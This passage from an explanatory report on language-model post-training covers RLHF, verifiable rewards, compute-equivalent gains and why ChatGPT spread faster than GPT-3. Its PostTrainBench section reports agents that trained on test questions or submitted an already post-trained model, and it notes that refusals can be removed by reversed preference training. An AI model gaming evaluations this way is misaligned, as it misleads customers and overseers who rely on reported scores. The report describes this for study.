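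InstructGPT also tended to accept false premises, probably because few of its training prompts contained them. When the researchers asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories. It also hedged too much on simple questions, which the researchers suspected was because they had told labellers to reward humility about what the model knew.

Labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, and most comparisons were judged by only one labeller. The labellers were contractors, mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. InstructGPT therefore learned the preferences of a small group working under OpenAI's instructions, and those preferences happened to suit its early customers.

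### Helpfulness and refusal

When training InstructGPT, OpenAI prioritized helpfulness to the user, even when a request was potentially harmful. The effect showed up in tests of toxic language. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful text, but its outputs were much more toxic than GPT-3's when the prompt asked for toxic text. Both results came from its improved ability to follow instructions.

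Developers can teach refusal with the same tools. The example answers can include polite refusals, and a labeller can rank a refusal above working instructions for making a poison. The loss then has the same form as when the labeller ranks a clear summary above a muddled one. The InstructGPT researchers noted that their techniques could be used this way, and planned to try it.

The difficulty is deciding which answer should rank higher. If labellers rank refusals too high, the model will turn down harmless requests, and if they rank them too low, it will help with dangerous ones. The right ranking also depends on the setting, since toxic text from a public chatbot could hurt people, but the same text could help a developer build a filter to detect it.

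Work on usability is hard to separate from work on safety because preference learning can improve both. A developer that gets better at it can make its model more attractive to customers and less likely to help criminals. But anyone who can train the model further can remove its refusals by using the same method with the preference rankings reversed.

### Learning from results that a computer can check

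Preference learning works poorly when labellers cannot tell which answer is right. For mathematics and programming, developers can often replace the labellers' judgement with an automatic check. This method, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, keeps the objective from preference learning "but replaces the reward model" (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026).

The inputs are problems and a way to check the results. If the task is to add up the prime numbers below 20, a program extracts the final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is 77 and 0 otherwise. If the task is to write a function, the program runs it on cases with known answers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also lists proof checkers, and hybrid systems that run tests and then use a learned judge to assess style, explanation or safety.

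Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a problem and gets four right. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation, compares each attempt's reward with the group's average, which is 0.25. The correct attempts are 0.75 above the average, so the algorithm makes their text more likely. The incorrect ones are 0.25 below, so it makes their text less likely. If all 16 attempts succeed or all 16 fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing. Many developers therefore keep only problems that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time, according to Lambert. Many also drop the drift penalty, because a check is harder to exploit than a reward model.

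Models trained in this way write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, so users don't have to split up a problem themselves. Before this training became common, users could get better results by asking a model to generate intermediate steps, or by sampling several solutions and choosing the most frequent answer. Reasoning models generate the intermediate steps without being asked.

To train a model to use tools, the developer rewards a whole series of actions. A coding agent might search a set of files, edit one, run the tests, read the error message and try again. If the tests eventually pass, training makes the whole series more likely. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) studies text problems about data structures and identifies three obstacles to combining skills: working through longer sequences than those in training,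 switching between skills, and using information from much earlier in the problem. Agents need to overcome all three before users can check only the result instead of supervising each step.

The automatic check limits what the model can learn. A program that checks only the final answer also rewards faulty reasoning that reaches the right answer by luck, and code that passes every test may still do something the customer did not want. Some models switch languages while reasoning unless developers add a small reward for consistency. There is no automatic check for whether a condolence letter is good, so developers still need human preferences for much of what people ask for.

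### How practice had changed by 2026

Developers now use much more data than OpenAI did for InstructGPT, and models generate most of it. In 2024, the Allen Institute for AI post-trained Tülu 3 on about a million example answers, mostly synthetic, and about a million preference pairs. It then used only about 10,000 prompts for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

The Chinese company DeepSeek changed the order for its reasoning model R1, released in January 2025. It started with more than 100,000 reasoning examples, then ran reinforcement learning on checkable problems until the gains levelled off. It used the resulting model to generate new training examples, filtered them, and tuned the model on about 800,000 examples, a quarter of them general requests. The last stage combined automatic checks with reward models for human preferences.

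By 2026, several developers were training separate specialist models for areas such as coding and mathematics, then combining them into one. They use multi-teacher on-policy distillation, in which the final model writes its own answers and learns from how the specialists would have continued them. Moonshot's Kimi K3 had nine specialist teachers, while Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and DeepSeek V4 each had more than ten. As a result, users can rely on one assistant for many kinds of work instead of choosing a different model for each. Practice still varies, and OpenAI and Anthropic have not published their full post-training methods.

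### Does reinforcement learning draw out skills or create them?

The dispute over the elicitation interpretation persists partly because reinforcement learning can reward only what a model already produces. Researchers often test the interpretation with "pass@k", the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts.

The comparison between a base model and its trained version can depend on how many attempts each gets. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems on 1% of its attempts, and training raises its success rate to 60% on the first but lowers it to zero on the second. With one attempt at each problem, training raises the average success rate from 1% to 30%. With 256 attempts at each, the base model has a 92% chance of solving each problem, while the trained model can solve only the first.

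*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems than their base models when each had one attempt, but that the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. This held in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained counterpart when each had 128 attempts.

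Lucky guesses could have produced this result, so the researchers read the reasoning behind the base model's correct answers to 25 of the hardest school-level problems it had solved. For 24 of them, at least one chain of reasoning was valid. Passing a set of programming tests by luck is also nearly impossible. The researchers concluded that the base model limits what current reinforcement learning can achieve, though they thought longer training or interaction with an environment might overcome this limit. Training a model to copy a stronger model's outputs, by contrast, did add new patterns of reasoning.

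A more detailed experiment found that the gain depends on a small share of token choices. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, gave 120 problems from a difficult mathematics competition to a base model with four billion parameters and to a version trained with reinforcement learning. Training raised the success rate on a single attempt from 10% to 19.3%. The researchers then had the base model write the answers, but wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed, they used the trained model's. This changed about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain.

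Making the base model begin with "Alright" recovered 35% of the gain by itself, and a user could have typed that word. But the later replacements contributed more, and using the base model's own most likely choice at those points helped much less. The base model could evidently do most of the reasoning once a few choices had been made for it. Whether making those choices is a new skill depends on how one defines skill. Each replacement also changed everything the base model wrote afterwards.

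Experiments on combining skills provide the best evidence that reinforcement learning can create something new. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) used a puzzle in which the model must combine numbers to reach a target. The researchers removed every solution of the form A/B + C from training, along with the longer patterns built from it. The base model could write such expressions but very rarely applied them to the right puzzles, even with 512 times the training budget. Through reinforcement learning, a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to use them, first with three numbers and then with four.

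*Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of problems so that the answer to one became part of the next. A four-billion-parameter model trained on these pairs reached 69% accuracy on chains of three problems, compared with 40% when trained on the original problems. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers the explanation that reinforcement learning improves the small steps a model can already solve until it can complete long solutions it did not produce before.

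Other attempts to combine skills failed. In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning raised accuracy on one geometry skill by nearly 70 percentage points, from 13%. But when researchers trained a model separately on common divisors and on the roots of polynomials, it did no better on problems that needed both. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning extended a model's ability to chain problems together only if the model had first seen examples of two-part chains.

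Qu's experiments suggest why the results differ. The models learned two operations on five-digit strings: moving the first digit to the end, and adding three to the first digit. Qwen3-1.7B could do each almost perfectly but never solved a test problem that required both, and reinforcement learning left its success rate at zero. After it had seen 100 examples that combined the two, reinforcement learning raised its success rate from 6% to 45%. Gemma-3-1B improved without any combined examples. It had also solved none of the test problems beforehand, but it had occasionally solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems. A few early successes seem to be enough for reinforcement learning to improve a model.

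All these experiments used fairly small models, and most used far less computing power than commercial developers do. Lambert notes that a single experiment on scaling up reinforcement learning can now take 10,000 to 100,000 hours of time on specialised chips. The limits academic researchers find may therefore be lower than those of leading models.

The adoption claim depends on whether a skilled user could have got the same work from the earlier model. The puzzle experiment looks like a gain in raw capability, because even a huge number of attempts before training rarely produced the right solution. The competition problems look more like a gain in usability. The base model solved 30% of them at least once in 16 attempts each, more than the trained model solved with one attempt each. A programmer with a thorough set of tests can run 16 attempts and keep one that passes, so the training mainly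 saves them computing time. Someone who cannot recognise the right answer gains much more from getting it on the first attempt.

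## How much of AI progress comes from post-training

Comparing post-training with pre-training requires a common unit, because ten points on a mathematics test and ten points on a writing test are different amounts of progress. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposed the compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match the benefit of an enhancement.

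### Compute-equivalent gain

To calculate an enhancement's compute-equivalent gain, a researcher measures the scores of two models trained with the same compute C, one with the enhancement and one without. The researcher then estimates C′, the compute at which a model without the enhancement would match the enhanced model's score. The gain is C′/C.

Suppose a model scores 40% on a benchmark where every tenfold increase in training compute adds 10 points, and an enhancement raises its score to 47%. Gaining those 7 points through pre-training alone would require 10^(7/10), or about 5, times as much compute, so the enhancement's compute-equivalent gain is about 5. On a second benchmark, where a tenfold increase in compute adds only 5 points, the same 7-point improvement has a compute-equivalent gain of 10^(7/5), or about 25. A modest enhancement can therefore have a large compute-equivalent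 gain if it helps with something that extra pre-training barely improves.

### The 2023 survey

Davidson and colleagues surveyed five kinds of "post-training enhancements": tools, prompts, scaffolds, methods of choosing among several answers, and better data for further training. The term is broader than post-training because it includes prompts and scaffolds, which leave the model itself unchanged. The table gives some of their estimates.

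| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of each use, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% | Same |
| Prompting a model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
| A scaffold for agents (LATS) | Over 10 on a coding benchmark | None | About 80 times |
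| Having a second model pick the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| Further training on carefully cleaned scientific text | About 5 in science, over 67 in mathematics | About 10% | Same |
| InstructGPT | Over 3,900 on following instructions, none on many language benchmarks | About 0.31% | Same |

Most of the enhancements improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and many improved it more than a 20-fold increase would have. The extra training usually cost less than 1% as much as pre-training, not counting the researchers' labour.

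Most of these figures are lower bounds, because Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own. For example, Toolformer outscored the far larger GPT-3 on several benchmarks. Davidson's team estimated that GPT-3 had used 20 times as much training compute, so Toolformer's gain had to be equivalent to more than a 20-fold increase in training compute.

The estimates are hard to compare because they come from different benchmarks. Toolformer was less useful overall than a model with 20 times the compute, because learning to use a calculator helps with arithmetic, while more pre-training helps with almost everything. InstructGPT's gain ranges from none to more than 3,900-fold, depending on the test. The figures also can't simply be multiplied together, since two enhancements may fix the same mistakes. Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any single estimate but thought that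 the estimates together showed the typical size of the benefit. The estimates are good evidence that cheap improvements were plentiful in 2023, but they can't show what share of overall progress came from those improvements.

### GPT-4 before and after post-training

A more direct approach is to test one model before and after its developer post-trains it. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, did this with GPT-4 in 2024. OpenAI gave METR access to the base model, and METR ran it and two released versions in the same simple scaffold, which let the models run commands and Python code.

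The test had 195 tasks from 12 families. Some involved programming, repairing a faulty server or building a small website, while others were science questions or rough numerical estimates. After weighting, the base model succeeded on 5% of the tasks and the version that OpenAI released in June 2023 succeeded on 30%, a gain of 26 percentage points (the figures are rounded). This gain was about as large as the difference between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 when both ran in the researchers' best scaffold.

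The researchers then tried to improve the agent themselves. They added tools for browsing, editing files and structured reasoning, and trained a reward model on 8,947 human ratings to choose the best of eight possible actions at each step. Success rose from 30% to 38%, which was not statistically significant. They took this as tentative evidence that outsiders cannot easily make a well-trained model much more capable, though they recommended a safety margin for later improvements.

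The 26-point gain probably overstates how much post-training added to GPT-4's underlying ability. The researchers spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model, and they thought better prompts would narrow the gap. They also chose some groups of tasks because an agent built on a later GPT-4 model could do at least a few of them. But their own 8-point gain may understate what outsiders could achieve, because the researchers could fine-tune the model only through OpenAI's restricted service.

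The comparison with GPT-3.5 also doesn't isolate the effect of pre-training, because OpenAI had post-trained both models. The experiment does show that, for agents in 2023, a strong base model was of little use without post-training.

### How developers divide their compute

Lambert (2026) said in a November talk, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, that complete post-training at the level of leading models was rapidly becoming too expensive for many researchers, much as pre-training had by early 2023.

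Developers rarely publish how they split compute between pre-training and post-training. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it showed a chart suggesting that reinforcement learning had used about as much compute as pre-training. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) reports that Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, disclosed spending more compute on reinforcement learning for its model Composer 1.5 than had gone into pre-training the base model. The article concludes that post-training now uses more compute than pre-training at leading developers generally. That conclusion is too broad to draw from a model specialised for coding, where automatic checks make reinforcement learning unusually productive.

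Even if the split of compute between pre-training and post-training were known, it would depend on whether compute was measured in calculations or chip time. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes that chips run at 15% to 35% of their peak speed during pre-training, but only 5% to 20% during reinforcement learning, because the model must generate so much text. At the midpoints of those ranges, reinforcement learning needs twice as much chip time for the same number of calculations. A developer that did half its calculations in each stage would therefore spend two-thirds of its chip time on reinforcement learning. Final training runs also account for only a minority of R&D compute spending, so the split within them does not show how much experimentation went into improving each stage.

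An experiment with chess suggests that the best share of compute for reinforcement learning grows with the total budget. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, pre-trained small language models on records of human games, tuned them on examples of reasoning about moves, and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share rose from 5% to 32% as the budget increased. Small budgets were better used to improve the weak base model, and reinforcement learning gave larger gains once that model was good enough.

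### What explains recent gains

Pre-training loss measures how badly a base model predicts text it has not seen. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this loss does not depend on later reinforcement learning. If two models have the same loss but different abilities, comparing them can therefore give a rough idea of what happened after pre-training.

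OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 are such a pair. Their losses were roughly equal, but they scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137. The scores come from tests with different settings, so small differences may mean little, but a 22-point difference between models with similar losses is hard to explain that way.

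Progress across the industry supports the same conclusion. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on Epoch's own index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared. In late 2026, nostalgebraist argued in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page on the forum LessWrong, that this speed-up occurred at OpenAI rather than across the industry. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar amount only in late 2025. The two dates would make sense if each company accelerated when it scaled up reinforcement learning, but the data are sparse and other explanations are possible.

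Some of the progress comes from computation used when people run the model. Reasoning models write much longer answers, and the philosopher Toby Ord has argued that this accounts for most of the benefit of reinforcement learning. He estimated that developers would need 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match 100 times more computation per answer. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that this estimate relies on a few points in charts from which OpenAI had removed the numbers on one axis, and that training methods have probably improved since. It also estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls roughly five- to tenfold a year. A gain that is expensive when first demonstrated can therefore become affordable to ordinary users fairly soon.

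Pre-training still contributes to AI progress. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss of OpenAI's base models had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, cites the same data to dispute the belief that pre-training had plateaued. A LessWrong commenter, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks OpenAI was catching up after two years of failed attempts to scale pre-training. Radar Digital reports, however, that measures of capability did not accelerate as much. The most plausible reading is that reinforcement learning supplied most of OpenAI's gains in 2024 and 2025, and that pre-training became more important again in 2026.

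### Dividing credit between factors that multiply

Shen and colleagues also found that models with more pre-training scored higher after the same amount of reinforcement learning and improved more with each further tenfold increase in it. They saw the same pattern in a one-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics. Both settings are much simpler than commercial training, but the finding creates a general problem for estimating what percentage of progress came from post-training.

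Suppose a model's usefulness is the quality of its base multiplied by the quality of its post-training, and both start at 1. If the developer doubles the quality of the base and triples the quality of the post-training, usefulness rises from 1 to 6, a gain of 5. How much of that gain is credited to each depends on which improvement is counted first.

| Order of counting | Gain credited to pre-training | Gain credited to post-training | Post-training's share |
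|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training first (1 to 2 to 6) | 1 | 4 | 80% |
| Post-training first (1 to 3 to 6) | 3 | 2 | 40% |

Both rows describe the same model and the same history. Calculating what would be lost without each improvement doesn't tell us how to divide the gain either. Without better post-training, usefulness would fall by 4, to 2. Without better pre-training, it would fall by 3, to 3. The two losses add up to 7, which is more than the whole gain.

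One could instead use logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. Post-training's share would then be log 3 / log 6, or 61%, whichever improvement came first. But this works only if post-training multiplies the usefulness of every base model by the same amount. If it doubled the usefulness of the weak base model but tripled that of the strong one, its share would be 39% if post-training came first and 61% if the better base model did.

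GPT-4's 26-point gain from post-training therefore depended on its base model, and the same training could have added much less to a weaker one. For the adoption claim, it makes more sense to ask how much the next year's work on each stage of training would improve on today's models. This question has an answer even when past progress can't be divided into a share for each stage.

### Can AI do the post-training?

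Post-training would become cheaper if AI agents could do it themselves. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they can by giving each agent a small base model, one high-end chip, internet access and ten hours to improve the model's score on a chosen benchmark. The agent had to find its own data and write its own training code. The full test pairs four base models with seven benchmarks, covering mathematics, science, programming, calling software functions, creative writing and health advice.

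The base models averaged 7.5%, and the versions post-trained by their own developers averaged 51.1%. In March 2026 the best agent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, reached 23.2%. Most of the agent's improvement over the base models was easy to get, because base models often failed only by putting the answer in the wrong format. Showing them a few examples in the prompt, without any training, raised their average to 18.1%.

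Agents had become much better at post-training by November. *TrainExplorer* (2026), which used the same base models and time limit as the original test, reports 36.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 39.0% for its own system. In that system, several agents search the research literature for training strategies and test one change at a time. The best agent in March had closed about 15% of the gap between the 18.1% achieved with examples alone and the score of the developers' versions. By November, the best had closed about 63%. Researchers are also starting to train agents specifically for this work, as in *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026).

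The agents do best on narrow tasks with clear answers. GPT-5.6 Sol's models averaged 94% at calling software functions correctly, compared with 85% for the developers' versions. In creative writing, they averaged only 26%, compared with 70% for the developers' versions. The comparison somewhat favors the agents, because each of their models had to do only one of the seven tasks, while a developer has to produce a single model that can do all seven and also refuse dangerous requests.

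This kind of post-training is already cheap for a company that needs a small model for one routine task. Renting the chip cost at most about $30 for each pairing of model and benchmark. In one nine-hour run, an agent raised a model's programming score from 0% to 37%, and using the model that powered the agent cost $4.62.

Someone still has to check the agents' work, because some agents trained on the test questions, and one submitted a model already post-trained by its developer. Claude Opus 4.6, the best performer in March, broke the rules most often, with 12 violations flagged in 84 runs. A customer who relied on the reported score could end up with a model that fails on new cases, so part of the saving would go to independent testing.

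Automation may therefore cut the cost of adapting a small model long before it cuts the cost of making a leading general assistant. The test provides little evidence about leading assistants, since its largest base models have only four billion parameters.

### Benchmark gains and usability

The same results help separate usability from raw capability. A skilled user can easily put examples in a prompt, so any part of post-training's gain that examples could also have achieved counts as usability. On graduate-level science questions, the base models scored 8.5%, well below the 25% expected from guessing. Examples raised this to 22.6%, and the developers' post-training raised it to 36.2%, so about half the gain was available to anyone who knew how to write the prompt. That share was about 9% in creative writing and close to zero in calling software functions. These are minimum estimates of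 usability's share, because a skilled user could also have tried longer prompts or picked the best of many answers.

Large gains on benchmarks may also bring little benefit to most users. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* warns that the speed-up since 2024 may be weaker on tasks whose answers are hard to verify. Someone who uses a chatbot to draft letters might notice little difference between two models with very different scores in mathematics. The reverse happened with InstructGPT, which was much more usable but scored no higher on many benchmarks.

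## Why ChatGPT spread and GPT-3 did not

ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, spread very quickly without a matching jump in benchmark scores. The bank UBS estimated from Similarweb's web-traffic data that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023. About 13 million people visited on an average day that month, more than double the number in December. UBS's analysts could not recall a consumer internet app growing faster in their 20 years of following the industry.

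GPT-3 attracted tens of thousands of developers in its first nine months. That number is not directly comparable to ChatGPT's user count, because the developers' products had users of their own, but none of these products is known to have grown as fast as ChatGPT.

### What changed between 2020 and 2022

OpenAI changed the base model, the training, the interface and the price at different times. The table combines OpenAI's announcements with its model index for researchers, which cfanz.cn reproduces in Chinese.

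| Date | Model | Base model | Post-training | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2020 | GPT-3 | GPT-3 | None | Paid API |
| January 2021 | davinci-instruct-beta, an early InstructGPT model | GPT-3 | Imitating answers written by people | Paid API |
| January 2022 | text-davinci-001, when InstructGPT became the default | GPT-3 | Imitating answers written by people and top-rated answers from models | Paid API |
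| Early 2022 | text-davinci-002 | GPT-3.5 | Same method as text-davinci-001 | Paid API |
| Late November 2022 | text-davinci-003 | GPT-3.5 | Reinforcement learning with a reward model | Paid API |
| 30 November 2022 | ChatGPT | GPT-3.5 | Reinforcement learning with a reward model, plus example conversations | Free chat website |
| March 2023 | gpt-3.5-turbo | GPT-3.5 | Tuned for chat | Paid API, at a tenth of text-davinci-003's price |

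Few people noticed the change of base model. GPT-3.5 is OpenAI's name for a series of models that it trained on text and code from before the last quarter of 2021. OpenAI had not announced GPT-3.5 before ChatGPT's launch (AIwire, 2022). Developers had by then been using text-davinci-002 for months, generally without knowing that its base model was newer than GPT-3.

The index also shows that reinforcement learning reached customers later than the InstructGPT research might suggest. The earlier InstructGPT models on the list learned only by imitation. OpenAI trained text-davinci-001 and 002 to reproduce answers that people had written and model outputs that labellers had scored seven out of seven. The first model on the list trained with a reward model was text-davinci-003, which came out days before ChatGPT. VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly* covered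 both releases.

OpenAI trained ChatGPT with the same methods as InstructGPT but collected new data. Trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model (OpenAI, 2022). OpenAI converted its InstructGPT data into dialogue and mixed it with these conversations. Trainers also ranked alternative replies for the reinforcement learning.

In an example from ChatGPT's launch post, a user asks about Christopher Columbus coming to the US in 2015. InstructGPT replied that he was very excited to be there. ChatGPT pointed out that he had died in 1506, then imagined what would have surprised him. OpenAI chose this example to promote its product, but its researchers had already identified accepting false premises as a weakness of InstructGPT.

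The chat format also improved the training data. John Schulman, who led the creation of ChatGPT, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2024 that completing text "in a nice or helpful way" was a poorly defined task, which confused both the model and the people labelling data. He said people had an intuitive sense of what a helpful robot should do in a conversation. Because the chat format contributed to both the interface and the training, it is hard to tell how much of ChatGPT's success came from each.

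### OpenAI's own explanation

Jan Leike, who worked on ChatGPT, told MIT Technology Review that it was "not a fundamentally more capable model than what we had previously" and that the same basic models had been available on the API for almost a year (Will Douglas Heaven, *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, 2023).

Leike was comparing ChatGPT with the GPT-3.5 models of 2022, so his remark does not rule out that ChatGPT was better than the GPT-3 of 2020. Schulman told Heaven that the models' scores on standard benchmarks did not differ substantially, but that ChatGPT was "more accessible and usable". It was better at inferring what users wanted, and users could reach the result they wanted over several exchanges.

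Their colleague Liam Fedus said the conversational data turned out to have a big positive effect. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, credited usability rather than the underlying model, specifically "both the RLHF and the interface to it", according to The Singju Post's *Transcript of Lex Fridman Podcast with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on GPT-4*. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the form of preference learning that OpenAI used.) These were informed impressions, but Leike admitted the team did not understand why ChatGPT had gone viral.

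The belief that little had changed also affected how OpenAI prepared for the launch. Staff and outside groups tried to make ChatGPT misbehave, but Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy, told Heaven that the team did not see it as a completely new risk because GPT-3.5 was already in use. Her account supports the safety claim, because she also said that ChatGPT's popularity after the launch turned many problems OpenAI already knew about into critical ones.

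### Christiano and Habryka on preference learning

In early 2023, Paul Christiano published an essay defending his work on RLHF against the charge that it had sped up dangerous AI. He argued that RLHF was not yet very important commercially, because imitating good answers worked nearly as well. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that ChatGPT had just shown otherwise. He called RLHF the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and guessed that OpenAI had made no other major updates to GPT-3.

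Christiano answered that capability had increased significantly between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Habryka's guess was wrong, though understandable given how little OpenAI had said about the new base model.

Christiano thought other changes mattered more than RLHF to ChatGPT's spread. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT as an assistant for the public, whereas earlier models were for developers, and had made it much easier to access. The public had also not noticed how much models had improved since 2020, or even how good GPT-3 was. He expected that supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect to RLHF.

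On his account, ChatGPT revealed a capability overhang that the release of GPT-4 would probably have revealed anyway. GPT-4 came out in mid-March 2023, so ChatGPT would have brought the public's discovery forward by about three and a half months. (Christiano also argued that withholding methods like RLHF stores up more abrupt change for later.)

Habryka then argued more narrowly that good training dialogues take a lot of work to produce and that RLHF gives a developer finer control over what a model avoids saying. He thought controversial outputs had been the biggest problem with earlier chatbots, while Christiano thought it was that their underlying models were far weaker than GPT-3.5. Christiano also bet that OpenAI had used supervised data for ChatGPT, which the launch post confirms.

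The closest thing to a test is the comparison between text-davinci-002, which was trained by imitation, and text-davinci-003, which added reinforcement learning. In comparisons Christiano had seen, the improvement was real but modest. OpenAI's documentation, in a Chinese copy at dao-ai, also describes the two as similar in capability. But according to the index, models trained with the same method may have used different data, so the training method may not be the only difference between these two models.

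Human ratings also helped select the training examples for text-davinci-002, so the comparison can suggest how much reinforcement learning added, but not how well OpenAI could have done without any human feedback. Scores on ordinary tasks are also weak evidence of how a model responds to people trying to make it say something offensive, which was Habryka's main concern.

Schulman's later account partly supports each side. He told Patel that outsiders could have made something "decently close" to ChatGPT by fine-tuning GPT-3.5, if it was available to them. He said they could also have come close by adding a chat interface to the instruction-following model that OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning and released shortly before ChatGPT. That model wrote good poetry but was less accurate about facts and about its own limits.

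But Schulman did not think one round of training on human-written conversations would have been enough. A developer would have needed several rounds in which people edited the model's own outputs, a process he described as more like reinforcement learning. Christiano was probably right that OpenAI could have replaced RLHF, though doing so would probably have taken considerable work, as Habryka said.

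### The $10 billion estimate

Habryka estimated that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, because it raised OpenAI's value and set off a race between Google and Microsoft. He attributed at least half of that effect to RLHF.

Christiano at first found the figure unreasonable. Habryka then explained that he was counting all AI spending in 2023, including spending inside large technology companies, and guessed that the total was between $200 billion and $500 billion. He also guessed that investment varied by about 50% from year to year, and that half of this variation depended on which products succeeded. By these guesses, the variation due to products was between $50 billion and $125 billion, and $10 billion is 8% to 20% of that.

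With investment defined this broadly, Christiano was probably happy to accept an increase of 2% to 5%. He also corrected the statistics in Habryka's favour. When independent causes combine, their variances add up, and a variance is the square of a typical effect. If total investment typically varied by $100 billion, that variation could come from 100 independent causes worth $10 billion each, because 100 × 10² = 100². An effect of $10 billion was therefore less remarkable than it had seemed. The inputs were still guesses, and another commenter thought $50 billion was a more realistic total for the major technology companies.

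Christiano and Habryka still disagreed about how much the money mattered. Christiano estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed very powerful AI by 1 to 4 weeks. Habryka estimated closer to 8 to 16 weeks, because he expected the new money to go more directly towards building such systems and to draw more companies into the race. Neither estimate measures ChatGPT's effect on adoption, since it could have brought AI to the public months earlier while changing the date of far more powerful systems by only a week.

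### Bing's "Sydney" as a comparison

Microsoft released its Bing chatbot, known internally as Sydney, on 7 February 2023, and Habryka soon offered it as evidence. The chatbot had a stronger base model than ChatGPT. Windows Central's *Microsoft shares the secret sauce behind its Prometheus model* reports that in the summer of 2022 OpenAI had shown Microsoft a model significantly more powerful than GPT-3.5. Microsoft later confirmed that Bing was using an early version of GPT-4.

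Even so, Sydney became hostile and repetitive in long conversations, and Microsoft had to limit their length. Test users in India had already complained in November 2022 that Sydney was rude, according to *Microsoft: This is how we integrated ChatGPT-style tech into Bing search*.

The writer Gwern Branwen suggested that Microsoft, in a hurry, had skipped RLHF and used only supervised training for Sydney, its Bing chatbot. If so, Habryka argued, Sydney showed what the next-best method produced, and RLHF made the difference between a viable product and an unviable one. Christiano replied that Microsoft could have trained Sydney much better with supervised training. Sydney repeated itself in ways that text-davinci-002 and Google's chatbot LaMDA did not, although neither of them had used RLHF. Habryka doubted that poor data was the whole explanation. He offered to bet that if Microsoft only added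 more supervised training, Bing would still fail far more badly than ChatGPT.

It is unclear what post-training Microsoft did before launching Sydney. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft that reducing inaccurate and bizarre answers would take time. The New Yorker later reported that Microsoft had used RLHF on its version of GPT-4, but did not make clear whether this was before or after the launch. Unlike ChatGPT at the time, Sydney also read live search results, including articles about its own strange behaviour.

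Sydney is therefore a poor test of whether RLHF works better than supervised training. It is better evidence that a strong base model and a chat window are not enough, because Sydney had both and still behaved unreliably.

### Cotra on scale and product work

In a 2023 essay drafted with the journalist Kelsey Piper, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra says she thinks scale, meaning larger models trained on more data with more compute, was by far the biggest factor in the improvement of language models. She also credits "schlep", the tedious work of turning models into products, which includes writing prompts, fine-tuning, adding tools and ordinary software engineering. She compares a language model to an engine and the finished product to a car.

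Scale and schlep also reinforce each other. Asking a model to reason step by step, for example, helps only if the model is large enough, and helps larger models more. Cotra expected schlep to bring major economic change over the following decade even if nobody trained a model larger than GPT-4.

She describes the difference between InstructGPT and ChatGPT as "essentially presentation, user experience, and marketing". Anyone with an account could already try InstructGPT on a web page called the playground. ChatGPT hid the playground's controls for "temperature", "frequency penalty" and "stop sequences", which are useful to experts but intimidating to everyone else.

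Cotra's account fits the history better than any single-cause explanation, but it leaves out the new conversational training that Fedus and Schulman thought important. It also counts both fine-tuning and packaging as "schlep", so it cannot show how much of ChatGPT's success came from post-training.

### Checking the explanations against the dates

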